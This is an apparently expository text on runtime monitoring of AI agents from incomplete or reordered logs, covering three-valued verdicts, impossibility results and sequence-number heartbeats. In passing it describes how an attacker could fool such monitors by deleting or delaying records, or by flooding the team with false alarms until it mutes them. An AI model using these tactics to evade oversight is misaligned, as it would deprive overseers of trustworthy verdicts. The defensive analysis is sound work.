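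Which verdicts the deployment team can trust depends on which records can disappear. Kauffman and colleagues suggest modelling the faults of a particular channel, such as one that guarantees delivery of high-priority messages but may lose the rest. If the surviving records keep their order and only deployment records can disappear, every reported violation is true, because the monitor has all the approvals and revocations. If instead only approval records can disappear, every "no violation" verdict is true, because a missing approval cannot hide a violation. The team could therefore protect approvals and revocations to rule out false alarms, or deployments and revocations to rule out missed violations.

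Corrupted records are much worse than lost ones. If any record can change into any other undetected, the monitor cannot give a trustworthy verdict on any rule that has more than one possible verdict. A checksum exposes accidental damage, so the monitor can discard the damaged record and treat it as lost.

In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) restate immunity and trustworthiness in a new logic and confirm that a rule is immune exactly when all three verdicts are trustworthy. They also correct some side claims in the 2021 article. For instance, the article's theorem that combinations of faults can turn any trace into any other is false as written, though a weaker version holds. These corrections do not affect the definitions of immunity and trustworthiness.

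### What a monitor can recover after a loss

Losing records does not always disable a monitor permanently. In *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017) study *transient* loss, in which records go missing for a while and then arrive normally again. They note that other methods either give up soundness or depend on recovering the lost events. Their algorithm examines an LTL rule offline and determines whether a monitor can check it soundly despite such a loss. A central idea is *monotonicity*, which Kauffman and colleagues take to mean that adding the lost information to the trace could not change a verdict the monitor has reached.

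The deployment rule shows what a monitor can and cannot regain. This time the Reviewer can revoke approvals, so the states are Not approved, Approved and Violated. Suppose the monitor knows that change 70 has an approval, and that it then loses an unknown number of records. It can keep a list of the states that are still possible:

| Latest information | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Approval | Approved |
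| Gap in the records | Not approved, Approved, Violated |
| Revocation | Not approved, Violated |
| Deployment | Violated |

After the gap, the monitor cannot determine whether the approval still stands. Once the revocation arrives, the approval no longer stands, whatever happened in the gap. The deployment that follows makes every possible state Violated, so the monitor can soundly report a violation without recovering any lost records.

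If an approval had followed the gap instead, the possible states would be Approved and Violated. The monitor could soundly report that the next deployment had a valid approval, but not that the whole morning was free of violations, because the Deployer might have deployed the change without approval during the gap, and no later event can rule that out.

In *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020), Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer treat loss as uncertainty about the monitor's current state. They construct monitors that produce no false violations under several types of loss. Some of that loss can be deliberate, since skipping events reduces monitoring overhead.

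The table above applies only if the monitor can detect that a gap occurred and when it ended. Kauffman and colleagues do not assume that the monitor can do this, and they list Joshi and colleagues' work among methods in which the trace marks where it has been altered. Without a mark, the monitor would still record change 70 as approved after the gap. If the gap had hidden a revocation, the monitor would wrongly clear the next deployment.

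## Reaching correct verdicts from a trace with gaps

Even a monitor with a perfect log has no records of what the system will do next. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, dealt with this by giving a rule one of three values after each finite sequence of events:

- true, if every possible continuation satisfies the rule;
- false, if every possible continuation violates it;
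- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

The deployment rule is inconclusive until a deployment breaks it, and false from then on.

A model of the system can settle some inconclusive cases. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) considers only the continuations that the model allows. Suppose the Deployer can never act again once the harness has shut it down. If the shutdown comes before any violation, a monitor whose model includes this fact can return true for the deployment rule, which would otherwise stay inconclusive. The verdict can be wrong if the model is wrong, but the tool catches some mismatches between the model and the system by rejecting traces that the model does not allow.

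All these continuations start from the received trace, so the definition treats that trace as the complete past. Basin and colleagues point out that this is not enough when messages are late or lost. For example, if the record of an approval is late, the value is false even though the deployment obeyed the rule.

### A timeline that starts as one gap

Basin and colleagues therefore allow for uncertainty about the past as well. Their monitor keeps an *observation*, which is a timeline made of points and gaps. A point is a moment at which an event occurred. A gap is an interval about which the monitor has no information, so it may contain many events or none. Before any record arrives, the observation is a single gap from time zero to infinity. New information can refine it in three ways:

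- Split a gap. When a record with timestamp τ arrives, the gap around τ becomes an earlier gap, a point at τ and a later gap.
- Remove a gap. When the monitor can show that no event occurred in a gap, it deletes the gap. Basin and colleagues number each component's messages for this purpose.
- Add information to a point, for example that the event was a deployment and that it concerned change 41.

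The last gap always extends to infinity, because no record can rule out further events. Gaps therefore represent both past events that the monitor has not seen and events that have not yet happened.

Unlike the method that tracked the possible states of change 70, this one also works without a warning that records are missing, because it treats every interval as a gap until the monitor has grounds to remove it.

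### Calculating with unknown values

At a point, the monitor can tell whether the event was a deployment. In a gap, it cannot. Basin and colleagues give each part of a rule the value true, false or unknown at each point and gap, and combine the values according to tables by the logician Stephen Kleene:

| A | B | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
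| true | false | false | true | false |
| true | unknown | unknown | true | unknown |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| unknown | true | unknown | true | true |
| unknown | false | false | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The negation of an unknown value is also unknown. An entry in the table is definite only if it would be the same whether the unknown values turned out to be true or false. For instance, "false and unknown" is false because one false part makes the combination false. Filling in an unknown value can therefore make an unknown result definite, but it never changes a definite one.

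In Basin and colleagues' method, "unknown" can enter the calculation at any part of the rule and at any time, whereas Bauer and colleagues' inconclusive value appears only as a final answer. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes the inconclusive value as a placeholder that means the logic has not yet assigned a truth value.

### "Since" and "until" across a gap

For a single change, the deployment rule requires that at every deployment there has been no revocation *since* an approval. "A since B" is true at an event if B held at that event or an earlier one, and A has held at every later event up to the current one. The 2019 article includes "since", but an earlier version of the method, in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), presents only operators about the future, such as "until".

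Number the points and gaps of an observation in order of time. The value of "A since B" at position *i* is then

OR over all *j* ≤ *i* of [ point(*j*) AND B(*j*) AND, for every *k* with *j* < *k* ≤ *i*, (if point(*k*) then A(*k*)) ].

Here point(*j*) is true if position *j* is a point and unknown if it is a gap. The formula searches for an approval at some moment *j*, then checks every later position up to *i* for a revocation.

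A gap can stop this search from giving a definite answer in two ways. It may contain an unrecorded approval, so the monitor cannot conclude that there was none. If the gap comes after a known approval, it may also contain a revocation, so the monitor cannot conclude that the approval still stood. Setting point(*j*) to false for a gap would treat the gap as empty.

Many gaps make no difference, however. For the deployment rule, a gap matters only if it falls between the deployment and the last known approval or revocation before it. Without such a gap, the value is true after an approval and false after a revocation.

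"Until" works the same way, but for later events instead of earlier ones. Suppose the Deployer must stay idle after an alert until a person clears it. If the monitor has records of the alert at 10:30 and the clearance at 11:00 but a gap between them, the value is unknown because the Deployer may have deployed something during the gap.

For rules with time limits, the monitor must also compare the limit with the time between two positions in the trace. The result is true if every pair of moments, one from each position, falls within the limit, false if no pair does, and unknown otherwise. For example, if a health check must run within 60 seconds after a deployment at 10:00:05, a gap from 10:02 to 10:05 is irrelevant because any check in it would be too late.

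### The deployment rule, record by record

Suppose the Reviewer approves change 85 at 10:00 and revokes the approval at 10:10, and the Deployer deploys the change at 10:20. The record of the deployment arrives first, then the approval, then the revocation. No two events share a timestamp, so each record is enough to establish what happened at its timestamp.

| New information | Observation | Rule at 10:20 |
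|---|---|---|
| Deployment at 10:20 | gap, deployment, gap | unknown |
| Approval at 10:00 | gap, approval, gap, deployment, gap | unknown |
| Revocation at 10:10 | gap, approval, gap, revocation, gap, deployment, gap | unknown |
| No events between 10:10 and 10:20 | gap, approval, gap, revocation, deployment, gap | false |

When the deployment record arrives, the correct verdict is "unknown" because the gap before 10:20 may contain an approval. The verdict is still "unknown" after the approval arrives, because the gap between 10:00 and 10:20 may contain a revocation. A naive monitor would report a violation at the first step and clear the deployment at the second.

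The revocation record rules out the approval at 10:00 and any other approval before 10:10. But the Reviewer may have approved the change again between 10:10 and 10:20, so the value is still unknown. Once the monitor can remove that gap, the value becomes false and the monitor reports a violation. Gaps remain before 10:00 and between 10:00 and 10:10, but nothing in them could change the result.

If the Reviewer had not revoked the approval, the monitor could have removed the whole gap between 10:00 and 10:20, and the value would have become true.

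These values apply to a single deployment. The monitor could give a verdict of "no violation" for the whole morning only if it had removed every gap between midnight and noon.

### Why definite verdicts are sound

Basin and colleagues rank the three values by how much information they carry. Unknown ranks below both true and false, and neither of those ranks below the other. Write [*u*] for the value of a rule on observation *u*, at a given time. Their theorem is that

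if *v* refines *u*, then [*u*] ≤ [*v*].

An unknown value may become true or false as more records arrive, but a true or false value never changes. The proof starts with the smallest parts of the rule, where a refinement can settle an open question about a point or a gap but cannot reverse a settled one. Kleene's tables preserve this property when the parts are combined, so it holds for the whole rule.

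A companion theorem extends the result to complete traces. If the records are accurate and the monitor removes only gaps that really were empty, the true trace is a refinement of every observation the monitor holds. A rule that is false on the current observation is therefore false on the true trace and on every other trace compatible with that observation, as soundness requires. So the monitor never has to withdraw a verdict, unlike the naive monitor in the example of change 61.

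The method sometimes returns "unknown" even when every compatible trace gives the same verdict, so it is not complete in the strongest sense. In Kleene's tables, "A or not A" is unknown if A is unknown, although it can only be true. Similarly, a rule that contradicts itself is false on every trace, but the monitor may not report this until an event breaks the rule outright. Basin and colleagues show that a monitor that caught every such case would have to determine whether an arbitrary rule can be satisfied, which no algorithm can do for their timed logic. Their algorithm is complete in a weaker sense, in that it reports every definite value that the three-valued calculation yields.

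A different limitation is likely to matter more in practice, since teams seldom write self-contradictory rules on purpose. In Basin and colleagues' design, the monitor removes a gap only when no component can still have an unreported event there. Suppose the monitor can show that the Reviewer did nothing between 10:10 and 10:20 but may still be missing records from the Deployer. The gap remains, so the value for change 85 stays unknown, even though the Deployer cannot approve changes.

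### Buffering and reordering

A simpler method is to hold records in a buffer, sort them by timestamp, and evaluate the rule with ordinary true and false values. This lets a team use any monitor that expects records in order. The method is sound if the buffer releases each stretch of the log only when that stretch is complete. Waiting a fixed time does not ensure completeness, as change 61 showed. But if the buffer waits until each stretch is complete, one lost record can block everything after it.

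Even when no record is lost, buffering can delay a verdict that the available records already determine. In the example of change 85, the violation is certain as soon as the monitor can remove the gap between 10:10 and 10:20, but a buffer would hold the deployment record until all earlier records had arrived. It would also hold the record of a deleted production database, even though that record alone proves a violation.

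Basin and colleagues compared their prototype with MONPOLY, an earlier tool that requires records in order. If a condition must hold for three seconds but fails at the start, the prototype reports the violation as soon as it has processed the event where the condition fails. MONPOLY reports it only when it reaches an event more than three seconds later.

If the monitor can pause an agent, a delay of even a few minutes may allow the agent to do more damage. The delay does no harm when the verdict goes into a compliance report that somebody reads the next morning, and buffering is easier to build and check.

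### How fast the method runs

The prototype stores its calculation as a graph. Each node stands for one part of the rule at one point or gap in the trace. Different data values, such as change numbers, have separate nodes so that the rule can match an approval to a deployment of the same change. When a record arrives, the prototype splits the nodes for the affected gap. It passes data values down to the smaller parts of the rule and truth values up to the larger ones, and outputs a verdict when the whole rule has a definite truth value.

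Recovery from a crash is simple because the order in which records arrive does not matter. The monitor restarts with a single gap and can replay stored records in any order, and its verdicts are sound throughout.

Basin and colleagues tested the prototype on synthetic logs of bank transactions, using a single thread on a desktop computer. Each log covered 60 seconds, so a run that took less time than that could have kept up with a live system. The rules concerned customers who make a transaction of more than $2,000:

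| Requirement after the transaction | Effect of disorder on running time |
|---|---|
| The bank reports it within 3 seconds | Almost none |
| The customer makes no other transaction above $2,000 in the next 5 seconds | Almost none |
| The customer makes no other transaction until the bank has reported this one | Rapid increase |
| The bank reports each of the customer's transactions in the next 6 seconds within 3 seconds | Rapid increase |

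To create disorder, they gave each record a random delay from a normal distribution and varied the standard deviation from 0 to 10 time units. At 100 events per second, the prototype checked the first rule in under a second when records arrived in order, and in about two seconds at the highest level of disorder. Disorder affected the last two rules more because the program has to keep more of the timeline open and match more data values. Memory use for these rules reached almost one gigabyte in some runs. With records in order, every rule used less than 50 megabytes except the last, which needed about 300.

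Simplified rules that ignored customers and amounts took much less computation to check. Records arriving out of order had little effect, even at ten times the event rate. The prototype could handle hundreds of events per second with data values and several thousand without. MONPOLY was up to a thousand times faster than the prototype on the rules with data that it could express. On the simplified rules, it was less than five times faster or slower. MONPOLY had been through several rounds of optimisation, and its records arrived in order.

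A monitor that processes hundreds of events per second is more than fast enough for approvals and deployments. It is too slow for a burst of 2,000 spans per second, like the one calculated earlier for the batch processor, so a team would have to send it only the kinds of record that its rules mention.

The experiments included late records but no lost ones, and every event carried a sequence number. They therefore measured speed, but not how often a verdict would stay unknown in a log with realistic losses. That frequency may matter more than speed to a team that has to act on the verdicts.

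Basin and colleagues also caution that the verdicts hold for the timestamps the components supply. If the Reviewer's clock is slow, a revocation made just after a deployment can appear to come first, and the monitor reports a false violation. They consider ordinary clock synchronisation accurate enough for many rules, including those with deadlines of a few seconds.

### Estimating what a gap contains

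A monitor can also estimate the probability that a run satisfies a rule when some events are missing from the trace. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) does this for monitors that deliberately skip some events to reduce the load on the system.

Stoller and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between states an observer cannot see directly. The model has a probability for each move and for each visible event in each state. Once the model is trained, the standard forward algorithm updates the probability of every state as events arrive. Stoller and colleagues extend this algorithm to traces with gaps.

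Suppose the monitor has records that the Reviewer approved change 86 at 10:00 and that the Deployer deployed it at 10:20, with a gap in between. Suppose also that, according to past data, the Reviewer revokes an approval in 1 percent of five-minute periods and never renews it within twenty minutes. The probability that the approval remained in force through all four five-minute periods is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96.

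The deployment is further evidence. Suppose that in any five-minute period the Deployer deploys an approved change with probability 0.5 and an unapproved one with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the approval still stood becomes

(0.96 × 0.5) / (0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.05) ≈ 0.996.

The three-valued method would return "unknown" here, as it would if the probability were 0.5. With probability estimates, the team can investigate the most suspicious gaps first and decide how much monitoring to do. *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering*, by Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues, describes a method that lets users trade accuracy against overhead by changing how often and for how long the monitor stops observing. Users can also change the number of "particles", which are random samples that approximate the full probability calculation.

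Reporting a probability of 0.996 does not make a monitor unsound, because a probability is not a definite verdict. It becomes unsound if somebody treats any probability above 0.99 as a verdict of "no violation". The records are still compatible with a trace in which the Reviewer revoked the approval at 10:10, and the verdict is false for that trace. Even with a perfect model, about four in every thousand verdicts based on a probability of 0.996 would be wrong.

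The model may also be wrong. The estimate rises from 0.96 to 0.996 only because the model assumes that the Deployer rarely deploys unapproved changes, which is what the monitor is supposed to check. An update to the language model behind the Deployer could make that assumption false. The calculation also treats the gap as unrelated to what happened in it, but an attacker who deletes the record of a revocation creates a gap where the violation is.

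## Why a monitor with a deadline must be allowed to answer "unknown"

The three-valued method returns "unknown" whenever a gap could change the result. Kekatos and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of violations, a monitor that never answers "unknown" will sometimes be wrong if records can go missing and it has to answer by a deadline. A team that has one minute to decide whether to roll back a deployment would prefer a definite answer every time, but no sound monitor can guarantee one for these violations.

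### Violations that a finite set of events can prove

A *witness set* is a finite set of events that proves a violation: any trace that contains all of them breaks the rule. A violation is *monotone-witness* if it occurs exactly when the true trace T contains at least one witness set W:

T breaks the rule ⇔ W ⊆ T for some witness set W.

"Monotone" means that adding events to a trace cannot remove a witness set from it. A missing record therefore cannot overturn a violation that the received trace already proves.

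| Violation | Smallest witness set | Monotone-witness? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the production database | One deletion | Yes |
| The agents together spend over $10,000 in a day | Payments that just exceed $10,000 | Yes |
| The Deployer deploys a change that the Reviewer has permanently rejected | The rejection and the later deployment | Yes |
| The Deployer deploys a change that nobody approved | None, since an earlier approval would excuse the deployment | No |
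| No health check runs within 60 seconds of a deployment | None, since a check in time would satisfy the rule | No |

For violations that depend on order, such as the third, Kekatos and colleagues exclude steps that are closer together than the clock skew.

The last two violations partly involve something not happening. Kekatos and colleagues can include such cases only by adding a new kind of event, in which an agent commits to having reported everything up to a certain time. A deployment and the right commitments could then together prove that no approval existed.

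### Two runs that look the same

A monitor is *sound* if it never reports a false violation or a false all-clear, *decisive* if it never answers "unknown", and *available* if it answers by every deadline. Kekatos and colleagues show that a monitor cannot have all three properties if a violation has a witness set that needs events from at least two agents, messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, and an adversary can drop them.

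Suppose the rule is that the Deployer must never deploy a change that the Reviewer has permanently rejected, and that the monitor must answer by 10:25. Consider two possible runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Rejects change 90 at 10:10 | Does nothing |
| Deployer | Deploys change 90 at 10:20 | Deploys change 90 at 10:20 |
| Network | Drops the record of the rejection | Drops nothing |
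| Received trace at 10:25 | Deployment of 90 | Deployment of 90 |
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |

The monitor has the same information in both runs, so it gives the same answer in both, and either definite answer is wrong in one of them.

The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Choose a minimal witness set W, meaning that no proper subset of W is also a witness set. Such a set exists because witness sets are finite.
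2. Choose one agent that contributes to W, and let w be its contribution.
3. In run 1, the agents produce exactly the events in W, and the adversary drops the records of w. The true trace contains W, so the correct verdict is "violation".
4. In run 2, w never happens and everything else stays the same. The true trace is W without w, which contains no witness set because W is minimal. The correct verdict is "no violation".
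5. In both runs the monitor receives the records of W without w, at the same times. Its verdict at the deadline is therefore the same.
6. An available monitor must answer by then, and a decisive one cannot answer "unknown". "No violation" is false in run 1, and "violation" is false in run 2.

The earlier example of change 17 applied the same reasoning to one received trace. The theorem extends it to every monitor, including one that uses a language model to read the log. Choosing at random does not help either, because a monitor that answers "violation" with probability *p* is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in run 1 and *p* in run 2, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of the runs.

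The monitor also cannot avoid the problem by answering "no violation, as far as the log shows". Kekatos and colleagues grade each verdict by how much of the evidence the monitor can account for, and they change "no violation" to "unknown" if the grade is less than complete.

Each possible policy for change 90 gives up one of the properties:

| Policy at 10:25 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
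| Clear the deployment | False all-clear | Correct | Soundness |
| Report a violation | Correct | False violation | Soundness |
| Wait for more records | No answer | No answer | Availability |
| Answer "unknown" | Unknown | Unknown | Decisiveness |

A sound and available monitor therefore needs at least three possible answers, including one it can give whether or not a violation occurred.

The theorem does not directly cover the original rule about approvals, because violations of that rule are not monotone-witness. But the same argument works with the verdicts reversed. In one run, the Reviewer approves the change and the network drops the approval. In the other, nobody approves it. The monitor has only the deployment record in both runs, so it must answer "unknown" here too.

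### What changes when an assumption fails

If one agent's events are always enough to prove a violation, a check on that agent's own machine can decide without waiting for messages. For example, the harness can detect a database deletion when the agent requests it. An external monitor still has to wait for the record of that request to arrive. Local checks also cannot detect violations that involve several agents. In the robot swarm that Kekatos and colleagues tested, checks on the individual platforms wrongly cleared all nine incidents, since no platform had broken a rule by itself.

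If the network loses nothing, a known limit on delay makes both definite verdicts possible, because the monitor can wait until the limit has passed. If an attacker can drop records, a missing record remains ambiguous. In run 2, regular status messages from the Reviewer could show the monitor that its evidence is complete, which would let it clear the deployment. In run 1, they could show only that something is missing, so the monitor would still have to answer "unknown". A limit that nobody knows, or that holds only after an unsettled period, is not enough for a monitor with a deadline, because the monitor can never be sure that a timeout is right.

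The theorem matters even to a team with no attackers, because the slow audit logs described earlier can deliver a record long after a five-minute deadline.

Without a deadline, the monitor can wait until the rejection arrives in run 1 and then soundly report a violation, provided the network eventually delivers every record. In run 2 it can never soundly report "no violation", because another record might still be on its way. It could display a provisional "no violation" and change it if the rejection arrives. The display would eventually be right in both runs, but a reader who saw "no violation" could not know whether it was final. That may be acceptable for a report that the team can correct later, but not for a release script that acts on the first answer.

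Kekatos and colleagues also assume that agents do not forge or alter records. Removing this assumption does not avoid the theorem, because it only takes away verdicts that the monitor could otherwise reach. With honest records, a rejection followed by a deployment proves a violation, no matter how many other records are missing. If the Deployer's harness could alter the recorded number of the deployed change, or somebody could forge a rejection in the Reviewer's name, the monitor would need independent evidence to prove even that violation.

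### How the result differs from FLP and CAP

Two well-known impossibility results in distributed computing look similar. The first is FLP, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published in 1985. It shows that in an asynchronous system, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of machines will agree on a value if even one of them may crash. This holds even though the machines have no deadline and the network eventually delivers every message, because the machines cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one.

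Kekatos and colleagues point out that their theorem involves a single monitor, so there is no agreement to reach. The difficulty is that the monitor's verdict depends on evidence that an adversary controls. Machines that make random choices can reach agreement with probability one, but a monitor that guesses at random is still wrong at least half the time in one of the two runs.

The CAP theorem applies to services that store data on several machines. When the network splits those machines into groups that cannot communicate, the service cannot guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that every answer reflects the latest change. Kekatos and colleagues compare this choice between consistency and availability to the choice between soundness and decisiveness in monitoring, where the deadline corresponds to the network split. The consequences differ, though, because a data service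 that refuses a request leaves the user with nothing, while an "unknown" verdict still gives the team a reason to investigate.

### Raising an alarm on every doubt

An operator may reasonably prefer false alarms to missed violations, and so want the monitor to report a violation whenever it cannot rule one out. Such a monitor is decisive and available, and it never gives a false all-clear as long as it identifies every case in which a record could be missing. If soundness only required never giving a false all-clear, this monitor would satisfy all three conditions and the theorem would fail.

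The two-sided definition rules out this monitor because in run 2 it reports a violation by the Deployer that never happened. A "violation" verdict now means that either a violation occurred or a record is missing, so the team can no longer use an alarm as proof in an incident report or as grounds for shutting down an agent.

If a monitor must report a violation whenever a record is missing at the deadline, it raises more false alarms the more often records are late. Suppose agents make 1,000 deployments a day, two of which break the rule, and 50 of the others still lack a record at the deadline. The monitor raises 52 alarms, of which about 4 percent are true. An attacker who can delay records can raise the number of false alarms until the team mutes the monitor, and then commit a real violation.

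Stopping on every doubt can still be a sensible policy when a stop is cheap and easy to reverse. Let *p* be the probability that an unclear case hides a violation, *F* the cost of stopping a legitimate action, and *M* the cost of letting a violation through. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If holding a legitimate deployment costs $100 and letting an unapproved one through costs $20,000, the team should hold any deployment with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of being a violation. If a stop means rolling back a database that customers are using, the cost of a wrong stop, *F*, may be as large as the cost of a missed violation, *M*, in which case the team should stop only when a violation is more likely than not.

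When the monitor cannot tell whether a violation occurred, it can answer "unknown" instead of reporting one, and the release script can hold the deployment on that answer. The team then gets the caution it wanted, and an alarm still proves a violation. Alternatively, the team can adopt a separate rule that every record must arrive within a minute. A late record breaks that rule, so an alarm about it is correct, provided that it reports the late record and not that the Deployer ignored a rejection.

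### Several monitors that may crash

A single monitor can fail, and sending it every record can overload the network, so a team might run several monitors that each receive some of the records. Each monitor could evaluate the rule on a combined view of the system if they could all agree on one. *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, explains that the FLP impossibility result prevents them from guaranteeing such agreement when they run at unpredictable speeds and may crash. One monitor may have to answer before it has heard from any other.

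In *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014) asked how many different answers, or *opinions*, a group of monitors needs. In their model, each of *n* monitors holds one piece of information about the system. The monitors exchange information through shared memory, never wait for one another, and each give one opinion. An outside observer then counts how many monitors gave each opinion. The only requirement is that no combination of opinions can result from both a correct state and an incorrect one.

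The number needed depends on how often additional information can reverse the correct verdict. Suppose four monitors each hold one time-stamped record about change 91:

| Records included | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Deployment at 10:30 | Violation |
| The above, and an approval at 10:00 | No violation |
| The above, and a revocation at 10:10 | Violation |
| The above, and a second approval at 10:20 | No violation |

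The length of the longest such alternating sequence is the rule's *alternation number*, here 4. The monitor with the deployment record may finish first, report a problem and then crash, so it cannot withdraw its opinion. A monitor that also has the approval record must be able to outweigh that opinion, and one that has the revocation record may need to outweigh both opinions.

Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that *k* + 1 opinions are always enough for a rule with alternation number *k*, so five are enough here. They also prove that for every *k* from 1 to *n*, some rule with alternation number *k* needs at least *k* opinions. Kekatos and colleagues summarise this work as showing that such monitors need three opinions, but that number applies only to some simple rules. One such rule, that every request must have an acknowledgement and every acknowledgement a request, needs three opinions even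 when only one request and one acknowledgement are possible.

The opinions in this result need not mean anything on their own, which makes them awkward for a person to read. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, instead uses a logic whose values have meanings, such as "presumably false, with a low degree of certainty". A rule with alternation number *k* needs at most 2⌈*k*/2⌉ + 4 values, so Change 91 would need at most eight.

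### Rules about order in a system that keeps running

These results assume that the system does not change while the monitors communicate, but AI agents normally keep working. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) removes this assumption and finds a much stricter limit, which holds for any number of opinions.

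The result depends on whether a rule is *real-time oblivious*. A rule is real-time oblivious if every run that obeys it still obeys it after any reordering of a finite initial part that keeps each agent's own events in their original order. A limit on the total number of payments is real-time oblivious, because reordering payments does not change the total. The rule "Deploy only after approval" is not, because moving the Deployer's deployment ahead of the Reviewer's approval breaks the rule without changing the order of either agent's own events.

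Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that crash-tolerant asynchronous monitors can decide a rule only if it is real-time oblivious. Monitors "decide" a rule if their answers always distinguish runs that obey it from runs that break it. The proof swaps neighbouring events of different agents. Each monitor observes what its own agent did but not exactly when it happened relative to other agents' events, so it can behave identically before and after a swap. If the monitors can decide the rule, both runs must obey it or both must break it. Enough swaps produce any rearrangement that keeps each agent's own order, so no such rearrangement can change whether a run obeys the rule.

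Unlike in the two runs of change 90, the obstacle here is that the monitors have no access to the order of events. No record is missing and there is no deadline. The theorem also treats the monitored system as a black box, so it does not cover cases in which the monitors can observe the message that carried the approval to the Deployer.

Being real-time oblivious is necessary but not sufficient. Castañeda and Rodríguez give the example of a shared counter whose readings may lag behind but must eventually settle on the right total. The rule is real-time oblivious, yet no monitors can report "no" exactly when the counter is faulty, because a reading that is too low today may still catch up. They offer several weaker goals:

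- Monitors may change their minds. If the run obeys the rule, each monitor answers "no" only finitely many times, and if it breaks the rule, each does so infinitely often. This is possible for the counter, though nobody can tell at a given moment whether an answer is final.
- Extra code around the monitored system can announce each operation before it starts and, when it finishes, attach a list of the operations announced so far. The monitors can then reconstruct an approximate order. They catch every violation of *linearizability*, a standard requirement that overlapping operations must behave as if each took effect at a single moment. They may also object to a correct run, but only if the system could have produced an incorrect run that looked the same to them.
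- Monitors may answer "maybe" when they lack conclusive information, with "yes" and "no" reserved for cases in which they are certain. As stated, this definition also admits monitors that always answer "maybe", so it needs an additional requirement like the liveness condition of Kekatos and colleagues.

The second option would require the deployment team to change the software around both agents and to accept some alarms about behavior the system could have carried out but did not.

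### Sending each record to several monitors

Redundancy can compensate for monitors that fail if the records carry enough timing information. Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, asked how many monitors must observe each event so that all the working monitors can reconstruct the complete run. In their model, up to *t* monitors may fail and messages may take arbitrarily long, but every message between working monitors eventually arrives.

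If monitors can fail only by crashing, and at most *t* of them crash, at least *t* + 1 must observe each event. With only *t* observers, all of them could crash before sending anything, and the other monitors would have no record of the event. Each monitor sends its records to all the others and waits until it has the records of all but *t* monitors, counting its own. At most *t* monitors are then missing, so it has the records of at least one that observed the event.

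If up to *t* monitors can also lie, each event needs at least 2*t* + 1 observers, so that at least *t* + 1 report it even if the others conceal it. A monitor accepts a record it did not observe itself only when *t* + 1 monitors report it, because *t* monitors could have invented it together. Someone who relies on the monitors' verdicts likewise needs *t* + 1 matching ones. To tolerate one lying monitor, the deployment team would have to send each record to three monitors and believe a verdict only when two agree.

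Rodríguez and colleagues also find that an honest monitor needs the complete run before it can report "no violation" on a rule that an unseen event could always break. With enough redundancy, the monitor can reconstruct the complete run even when delay has no known limit. But redundancy does not guarantee when the reconstruction will finish, so a monitor that must answer by 10:25 may still have to answer "unknown".

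## How a monitor can know that it has every record

Suppose the monitor has received nothing from the Reviewer since 10:10. The Reviewer may have been idle, its records may be late or lost, or the network may have cut it off. A monitor that cannot tell these cases apart has to return "unknown". To help the monitor narrow down the cause, each agent's harness can number its records and regularly send the latest number. The monitor must also detect when those messages stop.

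### Numbering the records

The harness that runs the Reviewer can number its records consecutively from 1. If the monitor has record 16 but not record 15, then record 15 exists and is missing. Kekatos and colleagues prove that this check never raises a false alarm, because the harness could not have reached 16 without using 15. If records arrive in order, the monitor only has to remember the highest number from each agent. If they can arrive out of order, it also has to remember which numbers it holds beyond the first gap.

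A monitor cannot tell from a gap whether the missing record is lost or late. In both cases, it abstains if the record could change the verdict.

OpenTelemetry's random span identifiers cannot replace these sequence numbers, because no identifier implies that another record exists. The harness also has to assign each number before any step that can discard the record. If it numbered only the spans that survived sampling, their numbers would be consecutive and the log would look complete. An action that the harness never records gets no number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

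The count also has to survive a crash, so Basin and colleagues suggest saving it to permanent storage. If the harness crashes during a save, it can add one to the number it restores. This may skip a number that no record ever had, which leaves a gap the monitor can never close. The verdicts stay sound, but some may stay unknown forever.

### The last record before a silence

A monitor can use record numbers to detect a missing record only when a later record arrives. Suppose the Reviewer approves change 92 in record 13, revokes the approval in record 14, and then does nothing more. If the network loses record 14, the monitor holds records 1 to 13 and finds no gap.

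A *heartbeat* solves this problem. It is a short message that the harness sends at fixed intervals, even when the agent is idle. It contains the highest record number so far and the time it was sent. If the monitor has only records 1 to 13, a heartbeat with the number 14 shows that record 14 has not arrived.

If the monitor holds every record up to the number in the heartbeat, it has everything the Reviewer's harness recorded up to the time of the heartbeat. This holds only if the harness is honest and its clock never runs backwards. Otherwise, a later record could carry an earlier timestamp.

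Basin and colleagues use the same idea to remove gaps from their timeline. Each component sends "action" messages about what it did and "alive" messages when it has done nothing for a while, and both kinds include its count of actions. If two actions have consecutive numbers, the component did nothing between them. For each gap, the monitor keeps a list of components that may still have an unreported action there, and it removes the gap when the list is empty. In the example of change 85, these messages would let the monitor rule out a second approval between 10:10 and 10:20.

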